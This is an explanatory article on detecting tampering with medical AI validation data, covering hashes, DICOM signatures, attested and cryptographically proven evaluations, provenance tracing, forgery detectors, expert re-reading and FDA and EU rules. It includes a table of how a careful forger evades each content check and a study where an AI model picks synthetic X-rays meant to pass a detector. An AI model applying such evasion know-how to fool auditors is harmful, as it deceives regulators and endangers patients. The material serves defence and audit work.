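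Requiring a second reviewer to approve changes makes a secret edit harder, but the two people can collude, and a busy second reviewer may approve everything. It also doesn't prevent the bias that comes from rechecking only the labels the classifier disagrees with, so the log needs to record how the reviewers chose cases to recheck.

Access logs record who opened a file as well as who changed it. They can help reveal leaks that hashes can't, because copying an X-ray doesn't alter its hash. An engineer who looked at the validation images during tuning would leave a trace only in the access log. The DICOM standard includes a common format for such records, as NEMA's contents list for the standard's security rules shows. An insider who can edit the log can remove the trace, so the log should be kept on a separate system. Even then, it identifies only an account, which several people may share.

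### Signatures inside medical images

DICOM is the format that most scanners and hospital image archives use. A DICOM file contains the image's pixels and a header with details such as the patient's name and the scanner model. It can also carry a digital signature. The signing software lists the parts of the file that the signature will cover, hashes them, encrypts the hash with the signer's private key and attaches a certificate that identifies the signer. Anyone can later change a part that isn't on the list without invalidating the signature.

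NEMA's *DICOM PS3.15 2024c* (2024) describes a creator signature, which shows that nobody has altered the pixels since the scanner or other equipment created the image. NEMA's *DICOM PS3.15 2026c* (2026) describes an authorization signature, which shows that the pixels are the same ones a technician or doctor saw when approving the image, but not that the approval was right. Signing software also adds a date, but this comes from the signer, so the standard offers the option of a certified timestamp from a third party.

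Signatures must then remain valid after an image enters the archive. The stricter of two sets of rules requires the archive to store and forward every value bit for bit. Under the looser set, the archive checks incoming signatures where it can, removes any that harmless reformatting may have broken, and signs the image again itself. A later user then has to trust that the archive checked the original signature properly.

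Few hospitals seem to use any of these methods. An expert quoted in Diagnostic Imaging's *Avoiding Hacked DICOM Images* blames manufacturers for not building DICOM's security features into their products, and wants receiving systems to warn users when a creator signature is missing. Clunie, the editor of the DICOM standard, instead describes hashes and signatures in *Medical Image Integrity Issues* as unusual, unnecessary and expensive, because people usually consider reliable storage and transmission sufficient.

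Clunie's argument works well for accidental damage. But a reliable archive will also preserve an insider's edit, and Clunie notes in the same slides that many attacks come from insiders. Managing signing keys for every scanner in a hospital could be expensive, but protecting one validation set is inexpensive because an ordinary laptop can hash 1,000 X-rays of 10 MB each in about a minute.

### When a legitimate step breaks the hash

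Before a hospital sends X-rays to a company, it normally removes the patients' names and other identifying details. This changes the file's header, so the file's hash changes even though the picture looks the same. The DICOM rules for this process also require a new identification number for each image and the removal of any digital signature, because the certificate identifies the signer. A scanner's signature will therefore rarely reach a validation set. The software that removes the details could check the old signature first and then sign the new file, but the rules don't require this.

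Compression causes the same problem. Lossless compression stores the same pixel values in fewer bytes, which changes the hash. Even dividing the compressed data into different fragments can invalidate a DICOM signature. Lossy compression saves more space by slightly changing the pixel values.

The company can tell some of these steps apart by making two hashes for each X-ray, one of the whole file and one of the uncompressed pixel values.

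| Step | File hash | Pixel hash |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the patient's name from the header | Changes | Stays the same |
| Recompress without loss | Changes | Stays the same |
| Black out a name printed on the image | Changes | Changes |
| Recompress with loss | Changes | Changes |
| Make pneumonia look more obvious | Changes | Changes |

The pixel hash changes whether someone blacks out a name or tampers with the image, so the hospital also has to document each step. For every image, it can record the hashes before and after, the program and settings it used, who ran the program and when. If the hospital keeps the originals, an auditor can repeat the step and check that it produces the same file. This works only if the program gives the same output each time. A program that assigns random identification numbers won't, unless the hospital saves the numbers and reuses them.

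DICOM files can store some of this information. De-identification software must record the method it used, and the Cancer Imaging Archive enters the specific rules it applied to each image. The header can also list equipment that has modified the image, with the date and a description. But someone who can edit the image can usually edit these entries, so the signed log should contain them too.

### Proving that someone ran the evaluation

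Matching hashes don't show that the company ran the model on the files, since someone could still report a false score. The simplest solution is for an independent organisation to run the test. Protected hardware and cryptographic proofs are alternatives when the company won't share its model and the data holder won't share its cases.

A trusted execution environment is part of a computer that the processor isolates from the rest, so even the computer's administrator can't normally read or alter what is inside. The processor can produce an attestation, a signed report of the software it loaded. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to test models in such an environment. The auditor and the model's owner first check the attestation, then send their encrypted files into the environment. The software there hashes the model, test code and dataset, runs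 the test, and produces a second attestation that ties those hashes to the result. A public log stores this attestation, so anyone can see which files the result belongs to.

The researchers tried this with Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small language model, on 500 prompts from each of three general benchmarks. The protected version processed 1.84 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics processor. At the researchers' prices of $5.80 and $0.12 per 100,000 tokens, it cost about 48 times as much as the graphics processor. Their introduction puts the ratio at 21.7, but that figure applies to a conventional processor without the protection.

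A single protected evaluation is still inexpensive. If a medical model wrote 500 answers of 500 tokens each, the protected test would cost about $14.50 instead of $0.30, and take 38 hours instead of 21 minutes. Limited memory was a larger obstacle because it forced the researchers to use a compressed version of the model. This version scored 51.4% on one benchmark, while the less compressed version on the graphics processor scored 58.9%. An attested score for a compressed model may therefore be wrong for the full one. Schnabl and colleagues expect newer protected graphics processors to run the uncompressed model and reduce the overhead to perhaps five times. An X-ray classifier should be easier to test this way because it is usually much smaller than a language model.

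An ordinary attestation describes the software at the start of a run, and a flaw in that software could let an attacker change the result during the run. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks writes to memory while the model runs and marks the result invalid if anything other than the requested operation has altered it. The prototype increased running time by an average of 7% for decision trees and 113% for simple neural networks.

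Users also have to trust the chipmaker and whoever has the computer. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) showed that someone with physical access to a server can forge attestations. Intel and AMD don't claim to prevent this type of attack. A regulator should therefore give little weight to an attestation from a machine in the manufacturer's building.

Zero-knowledge proofs let a company prove that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the data or the model, and they don't depend on special hardware. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) uses the term "verifiable testing" for a proof that a reported score comes from a declared test set and a particular model, which the company has fixed in advance.

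These proofs are becoming practical for small image classifiers. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) reports that one system took 88.3 seconds to prove a single output from VGG-16, an image classifier, while a later system took 2.2 seconds. At those speeds, proving outputs for 1,000 images would take about a day with the first system and 37 minutes with the second, though full-size X-rays would probably take longer. Proofs for language models take much longer. At the reported 150 seconds per token for Llama 3 8B, one machine would need more than 14 months to prove the 500 answers above. *Beyond Training* (2026) concludes that the technology still needs research and development, and reports that none of the four vendors it studied sold it as a product.

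Methods that need less computation also prove less. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), an existing system took 388.3 seconds to prove one run of a seven-billion-parameter model. The paper's own method records the model's intermediate values in a hash tree, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then reveals some of them for checking. This checks only part of the calculation, and it shows some of the model's internal values to the person checking.

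A hardware attestation or cryptographic proof can be valid even when the run it covers is unrepresentative. For example, a company could privately test 20 versions of a model and publish the attestation for only the best one. The data holder can prevent this by unlocking the dataset only for runs that are recorded in the public log, whatever their result.

### What a blockchain adds

A signed log can make old entries hard to alter, because each new entry includes a hash of the one before. But the log's operator could still rewrite the whole log or show different versions to different people. A blockchain is a log that many computers copy and extend under shared rules, so no single operator can easily do either.

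A public blockchain is useful if the participants can't agree on anyone to keep the record. For medical validation data, they usually can. If a regulator, two hospitals and the company each save the log's latest hash every week, a rewritten log won't match the saved hashes. A public blockchain would add fees and make it very difficult to remove patient information entered by mistake. It also can't be used to check whether a label was true when someone recorded its hash. Clunie lists blockchain among "purported panaceas". This is a brief warning on a slide, not the result of a study, but it seems right for this use.

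### When to take the first hash

A hash cannot reveal changes made before it was computed. Suppose the hospitals deliver the labels on Monday, someone at the company marks six missed pneumonia patients as healthy on Tuesday, and the data manager creates the manifest on Wednesday. Every later check will pass because the manifest contains the hash of the altered file. The signature and timestamp are genuine, but they prove only that the altered file existed on Wednesday.

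If the hospitals had hashed the labels before sending them, the company's file would no longer have matched the hash. Each file therefore needs a hash as early as possible, which for an image is when the scanner creates it. A creator signature from the scanner could reveal changes made by a device hidden between the scanner and the archive, like the one Mirsky and colleagues installed.

The best time to hash labels and have an outside service timestamp the hashes is when each radiologist submits an answer, and certainly before anyone runs the classifier on the images. If someone later uses the classifier's results to choose which labels to alter, the altered labels will no longer match the timestamped hashes. But the hashes will still match if a radiologist misread an X-ray or a supplier invented a patient before the labels were hashed.

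## Checking that the data was right to begin with

Finding faults that predate the first hash requires comparing the dataset with something outside it, such as the hospitals' own records, a new expert opinion or patients from elsewhere. Researchers have measured how well software finds copied images, wrong labels and AI-generated X-rays in medical collections. Nobody appears to have measured how often tracing or re-reading cases catches deliberate tampering, so the detection rates below for those two methods come from probability calculations.

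### Tracing cases to their source

Suppose a hospital wants to buy the pneumonia classifier and asks an auditor to check its 1,000 validation cases. She picks 30 at random and asks the hospitals that supplied them for each case's original X-ray, the doctor's request for it and the CT report used to label it. She also asks who collected the cases, where, when and why. The reason matters because X-rays saved for teaching students tend to show clearer signs of disease than X-rays collected from every patient examined.

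The auditor should choose the 30 cases herself and contact each hospital directly. A supplier who has invented patients can also forge paperwork, but would need an accomplice inside the hospital to add matching entries to the hospital's archive.

A sample of 30 cases is enough to expose large-scale fabrication. If a supplier invented 200 of the 1,000 patients, the sample has a 99.9% chance of including at least one. With 20 invented patients the chance is 46%, and with six altered labels it is only 17%.

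A sample drawn from the dataset can't include patients who were left out of it, so the auditor can also pick names from the hospitals' enrolment lists and check that each patient is in the dataset. The FDA's statistical guidance on diagnostic tests recommends a complete account of how many people a study planned to test, tested, analysed and omitted. The auditor can use that account to see how many missing patients to expect.

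Clunie notes that research images are usually de-identified permanently to protect privacy, so even an honest supplier may be unable to say which patient an X-ray came from. A hospital can avoid this by keeping a private list that links each study number to a patient. Its own staff can then look up the 30 cases and report what they find without showing the auditor any names.

Many public collections have nobody who can answer questions about the data. Gibson and colleagues want journals and data repositories to require provenance reporting. Dominy describes a proposal for a register of datasets validated by an independent body. The register would save each buyer from repeating the validation, but a mistake by that body would affect every buyer.

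### Checks on the contents

Other checks need only the files. They are cheap, but someone who knows about them can usually avoid them.

| Check | What it can find | How a careful forger could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact duplicates | Identical files under different patient numbers | Change one pixel in each copy |
| Near duplicates | Resized, cropped or mirrored copies | Generate new images instead of copying |
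| Impossible values | A scan dated before the patient's birth | Run the same check before delivery |
| Implausibly complete records | Tables with hardly any gaps | Delete some entries |
| Reverse image search | Pictures taken from websites | Use unpublished or generated pictures |
| Image forensics | Traces of generation or editing | Compress the images, or use an unfamiliar generator |
| Known disease rates | Too many cases, or patients of the wrong ages | Copy the published rates |

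The checks are still worth running because many people who supply bad data aren't careful, or aren't trying to deceive anyone. Gibson told Retraction Watch that basic checks would have shown instantly that the Kaggle stroke and diabetes tables didn't look like real data. Passing all the checks is also harder than passing any one of them. Deleting entries at random, for example, doesn't reproduce the gaps in real records, where several blood results are often missing together because nobody ordered the test.

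To find exact duplicates, the auditor hashes every file and looks for repeated hashes. Finding near duplicates takes software that compares what the images show. *CleanPatrick* tested several such programs on a collection of skin photographs in which 21% of the images checked had a near duplicate. It scored each program by AUROC, the chance that the program ranks a randomly chosen duplicate pair above a randomly chosen non-duplicate pair. Guessing would score 0.5. SelfClean, which uses a neural network to compare images, scored 0.92, and the 1,000 pairs it ranked as most likely to be duplicates all were. Perceptual hashing, an older method that gives similar pictures similar codes, scored about 0.5.

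The reviewers had looked for duplicates among pairs picked out by another neural network, which could have favoured SelfClean. The researchers therefore checked 450 pairs chosen by other methods and found 17 more duplicates. SelfClean had ranked 13 of these among its 5,000 most suspicious pairs, compared with 3 to 6 for the older methods. A near duplicate isn't always a fault, since a dermatologist may photograph one rash twice and record both pictures under the same patient.

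Reverse image search works well on pictures copied from the web. Barnett and Gibson used it to find that many of the "stroke" photographs on Kaggle showed Bell's palsy. The method is a poor choice for a hospital's own images, because uploading them to a public search engine could breach patients' privacy.

Comparing the dataset with known disease rates can expose crudely fabricated data, such as a stroke dataset full of 30-year-olds. But companies often add extra diseased patients on purpose to measure sensitivity more precisely, so an unusual rate is suspicious only if the documentation describes an ordinary group of patients. The comparison is also too coarse to reveal a few altered labels. In a sample of 1,000, changing six pneumonia labels lowers the share of pneumonia patients from 10% to 9.4%, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

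### How well the detectors work

Detectors for wrong labels and generated images promise to find faults that simple checks miss. Their results on medical images vary widely.

| Fault | Faults found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Near duplicates, skin photographs | All of the 1,000 top-ranked pairs were real | None in those 1,000 |
| Irrelevant pictures, skin photographs | 52 of the 100 top-ranked images | 48 of those 100 |
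| Wrong labels, skin photographs | At most 35 of the 100 top-ranked images | At least 65 of those 100 |
| Generated chest X-rays | 93.5% of 5,000 | 4.8% of genuine X-rays from a familiar collection |
| The same detector on another collection | Not measured | 59.4% of genuine X-rays |

The skin results come from *CleanPatrick*, where the label-error detectors did badly because about 32% of the labels were wrong, so a reviewer who picked 100 photographs at random would have found about as many errors as one who followed the software's list. The best detector's AUROC was 0.58, and several did slightly worse than guessing. The best AUROC on a collection of everyday pictures was only 0.61, so the difficulty isn't confined to medicine.

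The software's poor score may be partly due to the answers the researchers scored it against. Three dermatologists agreed closely about which pictures were near duplicates but much less about which labels were clearly wrong. On a third of the labels they checked, their majority view differed from the official answer, which a crowd of medically screened reviewers had decided by vote, so even a perfect detector would have lost points. Auditors who used the software's list to correct labels would face the same disagreement.

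Shahriyar, Sehili and colleagues (2026) report the X-ray results in *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence*, which studies how a repository could screen images submitted as real examinations. They trained a small classifier on genuine X-rays from one large US collection and synthetic images from one generator. They set its threshold to wrongly flag about 5% of genuine X-rays, then tested it on images from a generator not used in training. It caught 4,677 of 5,000 synthetic images and wrongly flagged 110 of 2,297 genuine X-rays.

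In a dataset with few fakes, most of the X-rays flagged at these rates would be genuine. If 20 of 1,000 X-rays were generated, the detector would catch about 19 of them and wrongly flag about 47 genuine ones. Checking all 66 would be manageable for someone who can trace them to their source. But when Shahriyar and colleagues applied the same threshold to 957 genuine X-rays from Indiana University, the detector flagged 568. A hospital using it on similar images would have to investigate most of its genuine X-rays.

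The hospital could reset the threshold using X-rays it knows are genuine. This would reduce false alarms, but the detector would probably miss more fakes. Resetting the threshold can't fully correct for the effects of image compression. When the researchers saved the images as JPEGs, a common compressed format, the detector's AUROC fell from 0.987 to as low as 0.841 because the scores of real and generated X-rays overlapped more.

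They also had an AI model act as the forger and choose the 20 most convincing images from 1,000. For one generator, this raised the number that passed an automated quality check from 12 of 20 to 19, but none of those 20 passed both the check and the detector. For the other generator, at most two of 20 passed both, no more than with a random choice. With only 20 images in each group, the test could have missed a small benefit. The AI model also had no access to the detector's verdicts. A forger with a copy of the detector could keep only the images it misses, about 65 in every 1,000 on the researchers' figures.

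Forgers can also edit part of a genuine scan, as Mirsky and colleagues did with lung tumours. *MedForge* (2026) provides images for building detectors of such edits: 30,000 real images, 30,000 healthy ones with a lesion added and 30,000 diseased ones with a lesion removed. False alarms are a problem here too. *MedForge-RSI* (2026) describes a detector that keeps notes on its own mistakes, including a warning that the shape of the diaphragm alone doesn't indicate forgery because it varies among healthy people. *CTForensics* (2026) attributes part of the weakness of existing detectors of forged CT scans to the fact that most were adapted from software for everyday photographs.

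Asking several radiologists to vote may identify synthetic X-rays better than asking one, but the evidence conflicts. In *Eyes Tell the Truth* (2025), individual radiologists recognised 74% of synthetic chest X-rays and 86% of real ones, and voting raised their accuracy to 96.7%. In *Perceptual Evaluation of GANs and Diffusion Models for Generating X-rays* (2025), radiologists declined to say which image was synthetic in about 42% of cases and were right only 50.4% of the time when they chose. The two experiments used different images, and newer generators will probably make forgeries harder to detect.

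None of these detectors can establish that an examination took place, so Shahriyar and colleagues recommend that repositories record whether anyone has verified an image's source, and keep that record separate from the results of any check on its pixels. According to RSNA, the ChatGPT X-ray study also recommends signing images when they are captured.

### Blinded re-reading

The best way to find wrong labels on genuine images is to have experts judge the cases again. The experts should have no stake in the product and shouldn't see the existing label, the classifier's output or one another's answers, because any of these could sway them on a doubtful case.

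The experts who recheck the labels should, where possible, have better evidence than the original labellers did. *Recommendations for the creation of benchmark datasets for reproducible artificial intelligence* (Sourlos, Vliegenthart and colleagues, 2024) recommends basing labels on a tissue sample or long follow-up, with agreement among readers as a substitute. For a lung nodule, that means a biopsy, or two years without growth. For pneumonia, a CT scan taken at the time would help the experts avoid repeating the original readers' mistakes.

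Re-reading every case is expensive, so auditors usually take a sample. Suppose someone has altered six of the 1,000 labels and the auditor picks 300 cases at random. The chance that she picks none of the six is

(700/1000) × (699/999) × (698/998) × (697/997) × (696/996) × (695/995) = 11.7%,

so the sample includes at least one with a probability of about 88%. The experts still have to notice that the label is wrong. The next table shows how much this matters.

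| Cases re-read | Chance of including an altered label | Chance of catching one if experts recognise 80% | If experts recognise 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 27% | 22% | 14% |
| 100 | 47% | 39% | 27% |
| 300 | 88% | 81% | 62% |
| 600 | Over 99% | 98% | 88% |

The right-hand column may be the most realistic, since X-rays that the classifier misread tend to be hard for people too.

An auditor may also find an altered label without recognising it as tampering. If the experts disagree with 3% of the correct labels because of ordinary differences of opinion, a sample of 300 produces about nine such disagreements alongside one or two altered labels. It is suspicious if every wrong label favours the product, but honest labellers who struggle with the same X-rays as the classifier would produce the same pattern. To distinguish tampering from honest error, the auditor has to compare the label with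 the answer the original radiologist submitted.

Re-reading also won't reliably expose generated images, because an expert can agree with an image's label without realizing that the image is fake. JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot* reports that radiologists in the ChatGPT study identified the medical findings with about 92% accuracy in both real and fake X-rays.

### Why checking only the disagreements fails

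An auditor who saves time by re-reading only the cases on which the classifier and the label disagree will miss all six altered labels. The classifier cleared those six patients, and their labels were changed to healthy, so the two now agree. The audit would cover 104 other cases, 14 labelled diseased that the classifier cleared and 90 labelled healthy that it flagged, and even experts who made no mistakes would find no sign of the tampering in them.

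Any corrections they made could inflate the score further. The FDA guidance illustrates this with 220 imaginary patients, each given a new test and an imperfect older one. The two tests agree on 211 patients, but both are wrong about seven of them. Checking the other nine patients against a reference standard shows that the new test was right about eight. If the company treats the 211 agreements as correct, the new test appears to have detected 45 of 46 diseased patients, or 97.8%. In fact, it detected 44 of 51, or 86.3%.

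The FDA adds that even tossing a coin to settle the disagreements would increase the apparent agreement, because cases can move from disagreement to agreement but never back. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, reports that the method is typically not recommended because its estimates are biased. Studying the disagreements can still help explain why a test fails. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* investigated the disagreements in a test for infected joints and reported the findings without changing the original accuracy figures.

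To get a usable estimate, the auditor also has to re-check some of the agreements against a reference standard. Suppose experts confirm the labels of all 104 disagreements and of the 80 patients marked diseased by both label and classifier. They then examine a random 200 of the 816 patients marked healthy by both and find that two have pneumonia. That rate suggests about eight hidden cases among the 816. Adding these to the 94 confirmed cases would put the classifier's sensitivity at 80 / (94 + 8) = 78%. The estimate is rough, because two cases in 200 are compatible with about two to 29 hidden cases and a sensitivity of 65% to 83%. But that whole range is below the 85% pass mark.

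### Comparison with a second dataset

The hospital can also test the classifier on data from patients elsewhere. Anyone who altered the original labels is unlikely to have altered the labels on this data too, so a much lower score is a warning sign.

Testing the model at a second hospital can expose large frauds. If a model found 80 of 100 pneumonia patients and someone relabelled 16 of the 20 it missed as healthy, its reported sensitivity would be 80 / 84 = 95%. If it again found 80 of 100 at the second hospital, the gap would be 15 points, far more than chance would usually produce. With only six altered labels, the reported figure would be 85.1%, and chance could explain the five-point gap. Testing more patients at the second hospital wouldn't show whether the labels had been altered, because the original figure is based on only 94 people labelled diseased and is uncertain by several points.

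A real gap between the classifier's performance on the validation set and at a second hospital can arise without tampering. Suppose the classifier catches 95% of severe pneumonia and 65% of mild pneumonia. If two thirds of the diseased patients in the validation set are severely ill, its sensitivity there is 85%. If only half of the diseased patients at the second hospital are severely ill, its sensitivity there is 80%. The FDA calls this spectrum bias when a study leaves out important groups of patients, such as those whose disease is hardest to diagnose. Differences in scanners and in patients' other diseases can also cause a gap. Sourlos and colleagues cite an audit of a fracture detector that did very well on outside data overall but made unusually many errors in patients with Paget's disease, which deforms bones.

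The auditor can test this explanation by comparing results for cases of the same severity. If the classifier catches about 95% of severe cases and 65% of mild ones in both datasets, the mix of patients accounts for the gap. If it catches far more of the mild cases in the manufacturer's data, she should check those cases first. She can also run a competing product on both datasets. Different patients would probably lower both products' scores, but labels altered to hide one product's misses would raise only that product's score.

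Public data is risky as the second dataset because it may not be independent of the first. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* found that 60 of the 169 studies it reviewed used one public collection of 400 cases or a direct copy of it. The vendor may also have developed its product on public images, as Sourlos and colleagues warn. Data from a hospital's own recent patients avoids both problems.

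### An order of checks for a hospital with little money

A small hospital can't run every check, and the manufacturer may have good reason to keep its validation cases private. Several hospitals considering the same product could share the cost of an auditor who examines the cases under a confidentiality agreement. The checks below start with the cheapest and most decisive.

1. Ask who collected the data, where, when and why, and how many patients the study enrolled, excluded and analysed. This takes an email. If nobody can answer, the hospital should disregard the score and needn't pay for the remaining checks on that dataset.
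2. Have the supplying hospitals trace 30 cases that the auditor chose at random, and some names from their enrolment lists. This needs a few hours from someone with access to the records, and is the best protection against invented patients.
3. Search for duplicates, impossible values, missing gaps and odd disease rates. Ordinary software can do most of this in a day.
4. Give an independent radiologist 100 cases drawn at random from those that both the label and the classifier call healthy. At two minutes each, this takes less than three and a half hours. It has a 54% chance of including one of six altered labels, compared with 47% for 100 cases drawn from the whole dataset.
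5. Run the product on the hospital's own recent patients, and include some it cleared when setting the reference standard. This costs more because every patient needs a reliable diagnosis, but it also shows how the product performs where the hospital will use it.
6. Use a forgery detector only if tracing has failed or raised doubts, and try it first on X-rays that are known to be genuine. Without that trial, the hospital can't tell whether a flagged image is likely to be a fake or just came from an unfamiliar scanner.

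## What regulators require, and what to do after a failure

US and EU laws require manufacturers to test medical AI systems and report serious harm, but they contain little about protecting the test data. The most specific recommendations are in guidance, which a manufacturer does not have to follow if it meets the law another way. Nobody appears to have measured whether any of these rules keep corrupted validation data out of regulators' decisions.

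| Document | Legal force | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| US quality rule for devices (Part 820) | Binding | Validation for the intended use, and the security and integrity of records |
| Section 524B of the US device law | Binding | Security of devices that can connect to the internet |
| FDA draft guidance of January 2025 | Recommendations | Independence, sequestration, version control and secure storage of test data |
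| AAMI CR515:2025 | Voluntary | Security threats to machine-learning devices |
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Binding, but postponed | Quality of training, tuning and test data |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Binding, but postponed | Accuracy and security, including poisoned training data |
| International good practice principles | Recommendations | Separation of training and test data |

### What the FDA recommends

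The FDA's draft guidance asks manufacturers to describe how they keep test data away from developers. The test data should generally come from different sites than the development data, and the FDA suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. Manufacturers should name the sites, give the collection dates, explain any synthetic data, and have a detailed plan for dealing with wrong labels.

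In the passage most relevant to tampering, the FDA asks companies to describe how they store both training and test data, including version control and security. It lists cryptographic hashes as an example of an integrity check against data poisoning, but does not require them or explain who should hold the original hashes. A company could therefore follow the recommendation even if it hashed a file only after someone had altered it.

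Some of the statistical recommendations would also make cheating harder. The FDA generally doesn't accept a primary analysis that ignores statistical uncertainty. For the weak pneumonia classifier, accounting for it raises the number of labels a cheater would have to alter from six to 14.

For software that rejects poor images, the FDA suggests a worst-case calculation that counts every rejected case as a failure. In the earlier example of 20 blurred X-rays, this would lower the reported sensitivity from 90% to 72% (72 out of 100), showing a reviewer how much the exclusions matter.

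The FDA also wants to know which version of the model the company tested, how it differs from the version on sale, and why the company repeated any tests. But reviewers would mostly read the company's own account of its controls. The FDA generally doesn't assess compliance with the quality rule when it reviews a 510(k), in which a manufacturer argues that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

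The FDA guidance was still a draft on October 2, 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that day that finalising it was among the agency's top priorities for the next 12 months. An earlier FDA agenda had put it on the second-tier list. The final version would still consist of recommendations.

The FDA has already finalised a related document, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which covers planned updates to AI devices. The manufacturer describes the updates in advance, and the FDA can authorise them together with the original product. According to the National Law Review, the plan includes the manufacturer's data management practices and its method for evaluating each update. This makes the validation file more important, because one corrupted file could let several weak updates reach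 hospitals without another FDA review.

The FDA's plans for generative AI are less settled. The agency published a discussion paper in August 2026, and Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering benchmark tests before release and periodic retesting afterwards. It is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring. Repeated tests on the same questions would increase the risk of leakage.

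### Binding rules in the United States

The US quality rule applies whether or not the FDA finalises its draft. It incorporates the ISO 13485 standard, which requires manufacturers to keep records of validation results and have procedures for the security and integrity of their records. The standard doesn't specifically mention AI test sets, but a label file is part of the evidence behind a validation result, so it is safer for manufacturers to assume that these duties cover it.

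Section 524B covers "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that attackers could exploit. Manufacturers must plan how to find and fix security weaknesses after sale, provide updates and list the device's software components. They must also have processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure. These requirements protect the classifier running in a hospital, but they don't clearly cover a label file on the company's server, because changing that file doesn't change the device.

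The AAMI report comes from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation, a standards organisation. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* says the report covers 15 types of threat, including poisoned training data, manipulated outputs and compromised software libraries. The FDA recognises the report, so manufacturers can cite it in their submissions, but they are not required to use it.

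Recommendations can still matter, because a company that can't answer the FDA's questions may face a delay. Hogan Lovells, a law firm that advises manufacturers, has noticed a "dramatic increase" in FDA questions about the security of AI devices, including data management and poisoning. Some of the questions were about products that don't connect to the internet and have only a USB port. The firm gives no figures, and its clients may not be typical.

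The FDA can also set binding special controls for a single type of device. The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026) reports that the FDA codified such controls for software that analyses capsule endoscopy images, to address risks such as algorithm failure and false positives. The FDA could use the same power to require that an independent party hold the test data for a particularly risky type of product.

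The US security rule for health data offers less protection than its definition of integrity might suggest, because it covers only identifiable patient information held by health-care organisations and their contractors. It does not apply to properly de-identified copies of a hospital's X-rays.

### Articles 10 and 15 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act uses "validation data" as engineers do, to mean data for tuning a model. A manufacturer therefore has to look for the word "testing" to find its duties for the 1,000 locked X-rays.

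Article 10 requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. Manufacturers must also manage the data appropriately, which includes considering where it came from and how people labelled it. An altered label is an error, so tampering with test data could put a company in breach of Article 10 even though the article doesn't mention tampering.

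Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Its clause on poisoning requires measures, where appropriate, against attacks that manipulate the training data set or pretrained components used in training, but it doesn't mention testing data. The same paragraph requires systems to resist unauthorised third parties who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. Changing a test label doesn't alter any of these, and an employee who changes one may not count as a third party.

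Article 15 still applies indirectly, because manufacturers must state a system's accuracy in its instructions for use. If six altered labels raise measured sensitivity from 80% to 85.1%, the stated accuracy is false. The Act also requires dated and signed test reports, which show who vouched for the score, but that requirement doesn't tie the score to a particular version of the label file.

The high-risk duties, including both articles, do not yet apply to medical devices. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on July 27, 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it moved the starting date to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, including medical devices that need an outside body's assessment. The new date is December 2, 2027 for a separate list of high-risk uses, such as ranking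 emergency patients by urgency.

Until then, manufacturers still have to follow the EU's Medical Device Regulation. Parchmann, Orzechowski and colleagues (2026), in *The ethical and regulatory framework of medical artificial intelligence*, reviewed EU and international documents on AI for diagnostic images. They found that the EU requires clinical evaluation, monitoring after sale, and security measures against unauthorised destruction, modification or loss of data. But they list "data integrity" itself and external auditing as recommendations.

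Parchmann and colleagues also conclude that security measures against malicious data alteration are not yet technically adequate. The concern is fair for images moving through a hospital, but less so for a fixed validation set, because comparing hashes can reveal any later change.

### International advice

In 2021, regulators in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom published ten principles of good machine learning practice for medical devices. Under one principle, developers should keep training and test sets independent and consider whether the sets share patients, equipment or sites. Another includes data authenticity and integrity among the aims of good engineering and security. The document doesn't prescribe a way to follow either principle.

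*AI Data Security*, which the US government issued with several allied governments in 2025, recommends tracking where data came from, checking it with hashes and using digital signatures to authenticate revisions. It concentrates on data for training and operating AI systems, but the same measures work on a test set. The guidance is not legally binding on device manufacturers.

### What to do after a failure

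Suppose 40 hospitals are using the weak pneumonia classifier when one of the hospitals that supplied the X-rays finds that six labels in the company's file differ from its own radiologists' original answers. No regulator appears to have published a procedure for this exact situation, so the following steps adapt ordinary practice for security incidents and faulty devices.

The company should first stop anyone from changing the file, even to correct it. If the data manager restores the six labels immediately, she may destroy evidence of when they changed and who changed them. She should make read-only copies of the labels, images, scoring code, model, outputs and backups, then hash the copies and give a set to someone outside the company. She should save the access logs quickly, because many systems delete old entries automatically. The investigator should be someone who had no access to the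 file, and should consider innocent explanations such as an unrecorded correction.

The company then lists everything that relied on the file, including every product and version tested on it, the alert thresholds chosen with it, regulatory submissions, brochures and research papers. If the file matched a trustworthy hash in March but not in June, any result produced between those dates is doubtful. If there is no earlier hash, every result is doubtful. The list should also include tools that other people built from the same data, because such tools can stay online after problems become public, as the stroke calculators based on unverified Kaggle data did.

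How far to restrict the product depends on how hospitals use it and what they would do without it. A screening programme should return to using radiologists if it can and they miss fewer cases than the classifier. If the alternative is no screening, continuing to use the classifier with a clear warning might be safer. A hospital where a radiologist already reads every X-ray may be able to keep the classifier as a second opinion.

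Restoring the six labels would bring the measured sensitivity back to 80%, but the company shouldn't rely on that figure either. Whoever altered those labels could have altered others, or replaced some images. The company needs new cases from hospitals that weren't involved, labelled by people who haven't seen the classifier's output. An outside organisation should hold the cases and run the test once, against criteria the company fixed in advance.

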